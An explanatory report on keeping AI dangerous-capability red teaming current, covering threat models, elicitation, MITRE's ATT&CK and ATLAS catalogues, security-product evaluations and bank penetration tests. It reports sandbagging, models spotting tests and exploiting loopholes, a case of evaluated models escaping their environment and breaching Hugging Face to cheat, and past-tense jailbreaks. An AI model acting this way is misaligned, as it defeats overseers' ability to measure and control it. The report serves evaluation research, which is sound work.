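# Keeping dangerous-capability red teaming current as attacker methods evolve

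## What a dangerous-capability test claims and how it goes out of date

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Most concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results inform decisions about release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the large developers' safety policies, under which a developer may have to add safeguards, limit access to verified users or withhold a model from the public if the model's measured ability crosses a threshold the developer set in advance.

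Red teaming comes largely from computer security, where it means testing a system by acting as someone trying to attack or misuse it. Testers therefore need some idea of what attackers do, which security teams get from threat intelligence, the evidence about real attackers gathered from incidents, investigations and monitoring. Some teams also practise adversary emulation, in which they copy the documented behaviour of one particular attacker, often using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. A test of an AI model also involves an imagined attacker, though its designers often don't describe that attacker.

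### From a failed test to a verdict of safety

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how someone could use the model to cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or addresses the risk before deploying it. If the model fails, the developer infers, usually without writing this down, that it lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy.

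The procedure starts from a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack or misuse the system, with what resources, by what steps and to what end. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An official wants to know whether a model would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure in the coming year, and is worried only about people who already work there. These insiders know the site, so skill at scouting it from outside hardly matters, but skill at moving between machines inside the network matters a great deal. The official therefore sets the threshold at code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time, against the security products that such sites use now or will install within the year.

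Suppose the model then fails ten times in a row. If the attempts are independent, a model exactly at the 10% threshold would do that about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), so ten failures are weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. Thirty failures in a row are better evidence, since such a model would produce them only about 4% of the time. More attempts make luck a less likely explanation, but they don't correct for a badly chosen threat, an unrealistic network or an evaluator who set the model up poorly.

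Cyber proxy tasks mostly come in two forms. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise, which the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. For instance, the model might have to exploit a flaw in a small login program to expose the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model can attempt a multi-step attack. It might start with one employee's password and have to work through several machines to reach the payroll database. Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score automatically, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that evaluators can usually score cyber ranges the same way.

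Getting a model to show its full ability takes separate work, which evaluators call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, allow repeated attempts, train the model further on worked examples and raise its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write on one attempt. They also build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. Other tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already had.

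### What the inference assumes

Several papers from 2024 examined the assumptions behind this reasoning. One assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm that a malicious person could find. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest routes as a shortcut, since a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. Evaluators would still need to know which routes are easy, and Goemans and colleagues concede that some attack methods stay secret for national security reasons.

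The proxy task also has to test an ability that the real attack requires. If an attacker can succeed without that ability, a model's failure on the proxy doesn't show that the model can't help. For example, a model that cannot discover a new software flaw might still help someone break in with a leaked password. The model also has to stay incapable for as long as people use it, as *Safety Cases* (2024) spells out. That is hard to guarantee when outsiders keep inventing better scaffolds, and harder still for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

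What a dangerous-capability test can claim depends mostly on how the red team's skill compares with that of the people who might misuse the model. *Safety Cases* requires the red team to be "sufficiently competitive with users" at finding ways to cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say evaluators must be better at it than attackers, because a test can only establish a lower bound on a model's ability. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but no number of failures proves that a different prompt or tool would also have failed. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that "They cannot show that it is safe," referring to the available tests (quoted in Zhang).

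Strictly, Krueger is right. For misuse, though, evaluators only need to get at least as far as the people they are worried about would get, even if that falls short of the model's true ceiling. "The model cannot do this" then means only that nobody with less skill, money and patience than the testers could make the model do it using methods the testers knew about at the time. The claim therefore applies only as of the test date, even if nobody records that date.

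How believable the claim is depends on the attacker. Evaluators can have advantages over the public, such as access to a version of the model without safety training and permission to retrain it, while the public gets only a monitored connection. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but doubt they can outdo states. The advantage mostly disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model on, which no outside evaluator can match. Skilled attackers have more reason to use a model as it improves or starts to save them serious money, which weakens the counter-argument that they would not bother with a model less able than themselves.

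Developers have done little to show publicly that their testing efforts match those of potential attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because it committed to intensive elicitation but did not justify why its efforts would match those of attackers. Zhang finds that the field leaves the attacker implicit or loosely specified, and proposes that developers describe the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and persistence before testing.

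### What has changed since 2024

These arguments date from 2024, when models were much weaker. *Safety Cases* judged the systems of its day "utterly incapable" of causing catastrophe, and recommended showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each dangerous task. A model that fails even the easier versions is far from being able to do the real task. With that much margin, the conclusion largely holds even if the test assumes an attacker whose methods are a year out of date.

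The margin between models' capabilities and the danger thresholds has since shrunk or gone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. Zhang reports that the company warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". The trend has continued in cyber. Later that year, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. When a model is close to a threshold, details of the imagined attacker that once made no difference can decide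 the test result.

Models have also become harder to test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, as hypothetical. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues had cited experiments that produced it, and they reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The clearest case came in July 2026, from an evaluation that demonstrated a dangerous capability in a way its designers had not planned. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the AI company Hugging Face and taken information that helped them cheat on the test.

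### Capability and safeguards

Everything so far concerns what a model can do without its protections. Goemans and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". A control argument is the claim that filters, monitoring or other restrictions will stop anyone from using a harmful ability the model may have. Testing that claim means attacking the restrictions, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

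Confusing capability tests with safeguard tests produces bad evidence. A model that refuses a hacking task scores the same zero as a model that cannot do it, and that zero becomes useless once someone finds a phrasing that gets past the refusal. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. Safeguard tests also go out of date as new jailbreaks appear, but this section is about capability tests.

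### Four ways a test goes stale

Attackers change their methods. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical benchmark from 2024 that contains none of the new classes of vulnerability prevalent by 2026.

Attackers also learn to get more out of an unchanged model. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of memory flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

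A simulated target can stop resembling real ones even if attackers' methods don't change. In the insider example, the result no longer applies once infrastructure operators replace the security products used in the test. Researchers do not always respond quickly to such changes. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that early datasets for detecting network intrusions were obsolete within two years but stayed in wide use for over a decade.

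Finally, a test goes out of date when it becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes building progressively harder evaluations since 2023 for this reason. CSIS cites AISI's finding that models' time horizon in cyber has been doubling every few months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Models can also score well by recalling answers from their training data. Gekker and colleagues recount a case in which a model printed the contents of a file it had never opened, including the correct flag, because the puzzle had been in its training data.

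These faults affect the result in different ways. An outdated attacker or weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while a memorised test makes it look more dangerous. An old target can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether real networks have since become easier or harder to break into. A saturated test gives an accurate score, but the score is the same for a model that only just solves everything and one that could do far more.

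They also need different fixes, which is easy to overlook when a developer announces a new test suite. Harder capture-the-flag puzzles fix saturation but don't update a five-year-old picture of the attacker. If the developer replaces every task at once, nobody can compare this year's model with last year's. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison alongside a live set drawn from recent vulnerabilities and competitions.

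### From a new method to a test result

A new attacker method passes through up to six stages before it shows up in a test result. An attacker uses it, and a victim, security firm or AI company notices it and then discloses it. Someone adds it to a catalogue, a test designer builds it into a task, and evaluators run the task on a model.

Delays can occur at every stage. Good attacks go unnoticed, so the first delay may be long and is hard to measure even afterwards. To shorten it, Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor both the use of their own models and the wider threat landscape, partly through industry centres where companies exchange warnings. Disclosure depends on whether the people who know about an attack are willing and free to talk. Cataloguing comes late by design because, as Zhang notes, ATT&CK records behaviour that people have already observed. Building the test means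 repeating the steps of the insider example, from threat to threshold, and then checking that the solution is not already online.

The last stage depends on the testing schedule. If a method takes nine months to get from first use into a finished test, and evaluators run that test every six months, up to fifteen months can pass between the method's first use and a test result that reflects it. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations, plus reassessment after material changes in a model's performance. Those reassessments would miss a change in attackers if the model stayed the same. Goemans and colleagues cover that case by having the developer revise its safety argument when the threat landscape changes.

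Not every method goes through all six stages. A company that catches misuse on its own platform can build a test immediately, before the method is disclosed or catalogued, and a good red team will sometimes think of a method before any attacker does. New elicitation techniques often spread faster than new attacks because developers post them publicly and compete on leaderboards, although some people have reasons to keep theirs secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to allow for what evaluators cannot see, but they accept that harm could occur before monitoring catches it. A developer that hosts its own model can then take it offline, but nobody can recall the copies once a model's parameters are public.

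## How MITRE updates its catalogue of attacker techniques

Cataloguing is the easiest to time of the stages between a new attack method and a test result, because MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the ATT&CK catalogue, publishes the date of every release. MITRE typically adds an attack months after its disclosure, and adds some more than a year after.

ATT&CK started as a fix for unrealistic red teaming. In a 2023 Help Net Security interview, *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital for cybersecurity*, Adam Pennington describes a MITRE exercise ten years earlier. Observers noticed that the red team wasn't behaving like real attackers, but they had no common vocabulary for explaining what it should change. They turned to records of real attacks, and the exercise ended with a spreadsheet of intrusion methods. According to the project's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK*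 (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the first public version came out in May 2015 with 96 techniques.

### What an entry contains

A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses stolen passwords as the example. The tactic is Credential Access, one technique is dumping credentials from the computer, and a sub-technique is dumping them from one particular store in Windows. A procedure is the exact way an attacker carried out a technique, such as using Microsoft's PowerShell scripting tool to inject code into the Windows process that holds passwords in memory.

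MITRE also keeps entries for malicious software, groups and campaigns. A group is a named attacker or a cluster of activity that analysts think belongs together, and a campaign is a single operation over a limited period. Group and campaign entries list the techniques the attacker used and cite a source for each.

Updating the catalogue involves deciding what counts as a separate technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a badly secured web page. They found no good data on intruders using it inside a network, and filed it as a detail of Exploit Public-Facing Application, a technique for getting in from outside. A test designer working only from the list of technique names would not see SQL injection, even though it is one of the most common flaws in web software.

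To write an emulation plan, a team picks a group or campaign, collects its techniques and documented procedures, puts them in a plausible order and reproduces the steps with similar tools. Strom and colleagues use "red teaming" only for exercises run "without use of known threat intelligence", in which the team tries to reach an objective undetected. They think ATT&CK helps there too, because a red team can use its list of known methods to look for alternatives that defenders are less likely to catch.

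### What evidence MITRE accepts

Most entries rest on public reports of real incidents, which Strom and colleagues rank as the best evidence that attackers have used a technique. MITRE also accepts private reports if public sources show that the technique exists, and circumstantial evidence of attacks that people are unwilling to discuss openly. It includes some techniques with no known malicious use, such as methods that red teams have published, if attackers seem likely to adopt them. MITRE explains in the FAQ that new methods "often get used in the wild quickly".

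MITRE is stricter about what it attributes to a particular group. It uses only open sources and refuses leaked or classified material. Analysts also aren't supposed to fill gaps in a report by guessing. For example, if a report describes malware communicating over ordinary web traffic, the analyst should not assume it used the usual network port, because attackers sometimes choose another.

Much of the material comes from outsiders, including security firms, incident responders and red teams. The release notes list about 60 outside people and organisations as contributors for v19 and 12 for v20. In February 2026, MITRE added an advisory council, which can recommend changes but has no authority over the catalogue (MITRE, 2026). Google and Microsoft have seats on the council, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which see misuse of their own models first-hand, do not.

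### Two major releases a year

MITRE publishes major releases of ATT&CK in April and October. It has tried other schedules, and its *Version History* shows three major releases in 2019, about three months apart. Pennington calls six months the "sweet spot" between the needs of organisations that build ATT&CK into their products and those that want new information quickly.

Smaller releases between the major ones mostly correct typos and data, and don't usually add content. v19 had two, the second in August 2026. The major releases since October 2025 contain the following, according to MITRE's *Updates* pages for v18 (2025), v19 (2026) and v20 (2026). "Enterprise" is the part of the catalogue that covers office networks and cloud services.

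| | v18 (28 October 2025) | v19 (28 April 2026) | v20 (13 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise tactics | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Enterprise techniques | 216 | 222 | 227 |
| Enterprise sub-techniques | 475 | 475 | 479 |
| Groups, all domains | 176 | 178 | 182 |
| Campaigns, all domains | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| Software, all domains | 910 | 949 | 971 |

The campaign total rose by only two between v19 and v20, so the catalogue is a selection of attacks. MITRE says in its FAQ that it tries to include most threat reporting but "can only get to so much".

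### How long two AI-assisted attacks took

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group, probably Chinese, that was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most steps of its attacks. Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November, too late for v18 of the catalogue, which had come out 16 days earlier. MITRE added the case in v19 on 28 April 2026, a little over seven months after detection. About three quarters of that time, 166 days, came after the disclosure.

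Writing the entry may have taken very little of that time. Staff retrieved Anthropic's report on 20 April, eight days before the release, according to *Campaigns*, a list of changes in v19 from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's joint research centre with industry. They may have read the report earlier and only updated the citation then.

The delay was longer in the second case, in which a lone attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry on the case, dates the first disclosure, by the security company Gambit, to late February. Gambit withheld its full technical report until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican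 government agencies, report says*.

The full report came out 18 days before v19, but the breach did not appear until v20, on 13 October, 186 days after the report and roughly 230 after the first disclosure. Responsible handling of the incident probably contributed to the delay, since the technical detail an analyst needs arrived about six weeks after the news. That may still have been early enough for v19, because MITRE was retrieving sources for other entries as late as 22 April.

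The other campaigns added in v19 show how much the wait varies. The table counts from the main technical report on each attack.

| Campaign | Activity | Report | Added in | Days from report to catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Polish energy sites | December 2025 | 30 January 2026 | v19 | 88 |
| Espionage with Claude Code | September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | v19 | 166 |
| Mexican government breach | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 April 2026 | v20 | 186 |
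| Operation AkaiRyū, spying in Japan and Europe | June to September 2024 | 18 March 2025 | v19 | 406 |
| Operation Digital Eye, spying on European IT firms | June to July 2024 | 10 December 2024 | v19 | 504 |

The two slowest cases each missed two releases. MITRE had retrieved the report on Digital Eye by February 2025, fourteen months before it published the entry, so the release calendar explains only part of the delay. More frequent releases could have let MITRE add the Claude Code case sooner, but would not alone have cleared the backlog.

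A late campaign entry matters less if the catalogue already included the campaign's techniques. MITRE maps the Claude Code campaign to 26 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them familiar actions such as scanning for weaknesses, stealing credentials from files and creating a hidden account. A test designer could have found nearly all of those in v18. The new element was an AI agent doing the work, and Anthropic has complained that ATT&CK lacked techniques for that kind of orchestration. v20 added more AI-related techniques almost a year after the disclosure.

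### Remapping after a release

A new release creates work for everyone who has built something on the old one. Version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. Stealth now covers hiding from defenders, for example by disguising a malicious file, while Defense Impairment covers breaking their tools, for example by switching off security software. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that adversaries did not change their behavior on the day of the release.

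Elastic, which sells software that spots attacks in a company's logs, labels its detection rules with ATT&CK tactics and techniques. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the company updates its own rules automatically, but customers have to remap the ones they wrote. They must decide whether each rule under the old tactic detects hiding or sabotage, though a few rules belong under other tactics.

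MITRE also reused Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, for Stealth. Alerts from before the change keep their original label, so a search for TA0005 can return old Defense Evasion alerts mixed with new Stealth ones. An AI evaluation that reported scores by tactic would have the same problem. A model's TA0005 scores from 2025 and late 2026 would cover different techniques, so a difference between them might not come from any change in the model.

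Emulation plans and test libraries need similar updates. SCYTHE, which sells emulation software, told its customers to search their detection rules and documentation for mentions of Defense Evasion. Someone also has to write tests for new techniques. Atomic Red Team is an open-source library of small tests tied to ATT&CK techniques. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) announced in March that the library's website now shows when each test was last updated and which techniques have no test.

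MITRE's own researchers also struggle to keep up. In *Sync Up With ATT&CK Sync!*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense says that projects built on the catalogue "fall behind and become outdated" with each release, and offers tools to speed up the migration. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) sets out the centre's plans for the year, which include updating its mappings between attack techniques and security controls to v18. That version was already 107 days old at publication, and v19 replaced it 75 days later. The centre plans to use AI to speed up these updates.

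### What the catalogue leaves out

Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the "vast majority" of discovered incidents never become public. Undiscovered attacks are also missing from the public record. MITRE has less evidence about persistent attackers targeting Linux and Mac computers than Windows, because there are fewer public reports of them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense collects anonymous sightings of techniques in real networks, which lets organisations share evidence without revealing that they were victims. These sightings help show how common the known techniques are, but they are less useful for finding uncatalogued ones.

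The catalogue mostly leaves out methods that attackers have not yet used, except for published research that MITRE expects them to adopt. In their introduction to v17, Robertson and Pennington say they want to keep defenders aligned with where attackers are heading "by looking at where they've recently been". This is reasonable if attackers change slowly. Pennington argued in 2023 that they do, because once inside a network they follow fairly routine sequences, and they were still using methods that MITRE had documented a decade earlier.

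Requiring evidence of use also keeps out speculative techniques. A catalogue of every conceivable attack would be useless to a team with time for only twenty tests. Strom and colleagues want to exclude theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. This is a good rule for ordinary network defence.

Leaving out techniques that attackers have not been seen using is a weaker rule for testing AI models. Some methods have gone unused because they were too difficult for human attackers, and a capable model could change that. Suppose a method needs three weeks of tedious work by a rare specialist. Attackers may ignore it, so no incident reports exist and MITRE leaves it out. If a model can do the same work overnight, the method becomes practical, but a test built only from the catalogue would not include it. Evaluators therefore need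 to supplement tasks based on past attacks with some based on what the model can do.

The catalogue also contains little about how attackers combine their steps. Tactics have no fixed order, and the Claude Code entry lists its techniques alphabetically. Account Discovery, which the attacker did inside a compromised network, therefore comes before Active Scanning, which helped find a way in. A model could perform every listed technique separately but fail to combine them, or it could find a sequence that avoids one of the harder steps. MITRE's research centre has a separate project, Attack Flow, for recording sequences. Sundar hopes that combining Attack Flow with a tool that predicts likely missing steps will make emulation plans faster to write.

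Intruders can carry out a single technique in many ways. For example, they can look up a computer's network settings with the Windows program ipconfig or with a PowerShell command, and a defence that watches for the first may miss the second. Strom and colleagues warn that nobody can know every procedure in advance, and that complete coverage of ATT&CK is unrealistic. Many organisations still measure themselves by coverage. Virkud, Inam and colleagues ask whether coverage is a suitable measure of security in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*

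### ATLAS and its maturity labels

MITRE runs a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. ATLAS is more useful for testing an AI product's defences than for testing whether a model could attack a company's network. But MITRE has handled speculation and speed differently in ATLAS.

Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has carried a "technique maturity" label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATLAS defines three levels:

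- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A new method can therefore enter the catalogue before anyone has used it maliciously, and users can decide how much evidence they need. A company with a small budget might test only the realized techniques. An evaluator checking a model that will be available for two years would also want to test the feasible ones, because some could be used in real attacks in that time. ATT&CK also contains some techniques without known malicious use, but readers have to infer this from the examples and sources in each entry.

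Someone has to notice when an attacker first uses a feasible technique and change its label from "feasible," the lowest, to "realized," the highest. The labels rank techniques by evidence rather than danger, so a crude trick that worked once ranks above a devastating method shown only in a laboratory.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS is now released monthly. MITRE has also started publishing rapid response reports on major AI security incidents. If ATT&CK had been released monthly and staff had written the entry promptly, the Claude Code campaign could have been in the catalogue by the end of 2025. Downstream users would have had to remap more often, although MITRE could limit that by adding new attacks monthly and saving changes to the categories for April and October.

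ATLAS is still fairly small. Its September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 84 techniques and 42 case studies for a later version. Work on emulating attacks is also at an early stage. Cunningham and Dotter describe initial scenarios for prompt injection against company chatbots, with code that lets testers swap in a different model. They plan to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's emulation software.

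## Scripted attackers in product tests and improvised attackers in bank tests

ATT&CK is a list of methods, so someone has to build an attack from it before it can be used in a test. MITRE does this in its yearly ATT&CK Evaluations of commercial security products. Its staff attack a test network with the documented methods of a real group, in a fixed order, and record what each product detects. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU use a less scripted test, in which hired hackers get a goal inside a real bank, a briefing on who might attack it, and several months to find their own way in.

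### From a real attacker to a script

Most products in the evaluations are endpoint detection and response tools, which watch a company's computers for signs of intrusion. Vendors volunteer for the evaluations, and in 2023 they also paid to take part, according to MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that then ran the programme.

A round starts with the choice of attacker. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes an intelligence team that surveys common threats, studies reports and malware samples, and breaks down how the chosen groups operate. MITRE Engenuity picked Turla, a Russian espionage group, for the 2023 round partly because of the "breadth of open-source reporting on its tradecraft". A script needs that much detail, but preferring well-documented groups makes new groups and those good at staying hidden less likely to be chosen.

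A second team writes the attack, builds a network for an invented victim, and makes its own versions of the attackers' tools. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* explains that the team also varies how it carries out a technique. Detection specialists then review the attack and decide what a product should detect. MITRE publishes its plans, and ATT&CK Evaluations' *Emulation Plans* links each one to a named attacker and cites the public reports it is based on.

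Testing a product takes several days. In 2024, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE ran the detection rounds first. It then gave the vendor a day to change its settings and try again, and finished with a round that tested whether the product could block attacks.

MITRE scores each small action in the script separately. An action that triggers no alert gets "None". An alert gets one of three grades: General if it only flags something suspicious, Tactic if it shows what the attacker was trying to achieve, and Technique if it shows how the attacker tried to achieve it. According to Sophos, a regular participant, all three count towards "analytic coverage". In 2022 SentinelOne reported 108 detections out of 109, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025).

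MITRE doesn't rank the products, so the vendors do it themselves. Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score of 2023. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, but they counted steps that their products had logged without raising an alert.

### The 2025 round

MITRE (2025) published the results of the 2025 round on 10 December. One of the round's two attackers was Scattered Spider, a loose criminal group known for tricking people into giving up their logins. In the script, an employee gets an email that seems to come from the IT department and signs in on a fake page, which lets the attacker take over the session. The attacker moves from the office network into the company's Amazon cloud account, then copies out confidential files. MITRE had never emulated an attack in the cloud before.

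The other attacker was Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group that uses custom malware and tries to stay hidden for a long time. MITRE also included ATT&CK's Reconnaissance tactic for the first time, so products could get credit for detecting an attack early.

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a test network that was larger and more realistic than in earlier rounds. Some machines on it did not run the vendor's software, much like a contractor's laptop in a real office, and these were a blind spot for many products.

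Products with the same coverage could be very different to work with. CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported detecting 100% of the attack, but CrowdStrike's product generated a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos's generated hundreds. Forrester notes that a product's console may hide some of the less serious alerts, and that vendors with few alerts did not necessarily detect less, because they had grouped related alerts into a single case.

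MITRE also planned seven tests of whether products could stop an attack. Five covered stolen credentials, an attack spreading from an unmanaged device, malware at the point of entry, malware moving through the network, and a compromised Amazon account. A sixth consisted entirely of harmless activity that the products should have left alone. Three of the eleven products (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) blocked some of it and would have interrupted legitimate work.

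MITRE dropped the seventh test, in which an attacker tampers with the identity provider, the service that signs employees in to their applications, by changing which other systems it trusts. Forrester attributes this to the difficulty of telling the attack apart from legitimate administration. The omission leaves an awkward gap in an evaluation based on Scattered Spider, a group that specialises in abusing logins. A real security team would face the same ambiguity, but it could check with the administrator.

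Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) compares the scripts with public reports of the two groups' real attacks. Much of the Mustang Panda script closely follows a report by the security company Trend Micro, but in places the script made the attack easier than it would be on a real network. The intruder went straight from the first infected computer to the server that controls the network, without first having to steal a more powerful account. The "office" computers also ran in the same Amazon organisation as the cloud machines, which is unusual. Sophos still rated the realism as high, but it had just reported a perfect detection score and so had reason to speak well of the test.

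### Why vendors left

Thirty vendors took part in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Only nine of the 2023 vendors took part in 2025.

The best-known vendors to skip the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations were Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, which gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said Microsoft wanted to focus on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers. Palo Alto Networks also cited product development, and said it had detected 100% of techniques in the previous two rounds. A vendor with that record has little to gain from another round and could easily do worse.

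In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that the test takes a lot of vendors' time and conceded that MITRE may have made it too hard that year. MITRE had also let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", although CrowdStrike took part.

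Outsiders can't easily check Palo Alto Networks' excuse that it would rather build products, but it probably isn't the full story. By September 2026 the company had joined PIVOT, a new test from the British company SE Labs, along with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos. PIVOT may take up less of Palo Alto's engineers' time, though.

The departures make it hard to tell whether products are improving. Techzine reports average detection scores of 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. In 2024 about two thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack. In 2025 the average was close to 100%, so the test is saturated. The jump could be due to better products or to the absence of weaker ones.

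### Where the script falls short

The scripted attacker doesn't react to the defender. If a product raises an alert at step three of a detection round, MITRE carries out step four regardless. A real intruder who suspected they had been detected might switch tools, go quiet for a month or give up. The detection score therefore measures whether a product notices particular actions, not whether a company would keep the attacker out.

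Vendors can also tune their products for the test. Techzine calls it a kind of open-book exam, because MITRE announces the attacker in advance and vendors can adjust their tools along the way. In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity, partly to penalise products that raise an alert about everything. Some vendors' products still raised alerts about this activity, using settings that would overwhelm a real security team.

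Scoring a chain of steps causes another problem. Techzine cites Forrester's criticism that some 2024 scores depended on success at an earlier stage, so one missed alert could count as two failures. In a blocking test, a product that stops the first step is never tested on the later ones. MITRE dealt with that in 2024 by testing protection on short sequences of related actions. Those tests show which parts of an attack a product can block, but not how the whole attack would have gone.

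Finally, the script replays attacks that have already been reported. In the 2025 round, the emulated Mustang Panda controlled its victims' computers through a feature of a Microsoft code editor. Researchers had publicly reported in September 2024 that the group did this, fifteen months before MITRE published the results. This delay is separate from the catalogue's release cycle, since the team also works from the original reports.

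The main argument for a script is that every product faces the same attack. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* calls the evaluations "measurable and repeatable". If one product detects a stolen password and another doesn't, the difference comes from the products or their settings. If the testers improvised, the difference could instead come from their having a better idea on one day than on another. A company can also rerun a published plan on its own network after changing its defences. However, results are only comparable within a round. Clancy warns against treating the evaluations as a benchmark over time, because the attackers change every year.

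Some of the script's faults can be fixed while keeping results comparable. PIVOT puts every product through the same scenarios, but SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* says the company doesn't disclose the threat groups until testing is complete. Vendors also aren't told when attacks will come, and SE Labs bars artificial configurations. The first public results are due in January 2027.

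MITRE has itself used a closed-book format in its evaluation of managed security services, where participants did not learn who the attacker was until the end (Iwuozor, 2021, *MITRE Expands Security Testing to Services, Deception Tools & More*). For the 2026 product round, *RSAC Conference 2026* (MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026) promised a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results". These changes make it harder to tune for the test, but an attacker following a secret script still doesn't adapt.

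### Hackers inside real banks

The Bank of England launched its testing scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for authorities across the EU. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made these tests, which it calls threat-led penetration tests, compulsory for financial firms that regulators identify as important enough.

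Article 26 of DORA requires a test at least every three years, though a regulator can ask a firm to test more or less often. The test has to cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and run on the live systems behind them. A supplementary EU regulation, 2025/1190, requires the active attack to last at least twelve weeks.

First, an intelligence provider combines evidence about groups that attack the sector with whatever an attacker could find out about the firm being tested, such as exposed systems, leaked passwords and the names of key staff. It then proposes scenarios. The control team, a handful of employees who know about the test, selects at least three, and the testers turn them into an attack plan.

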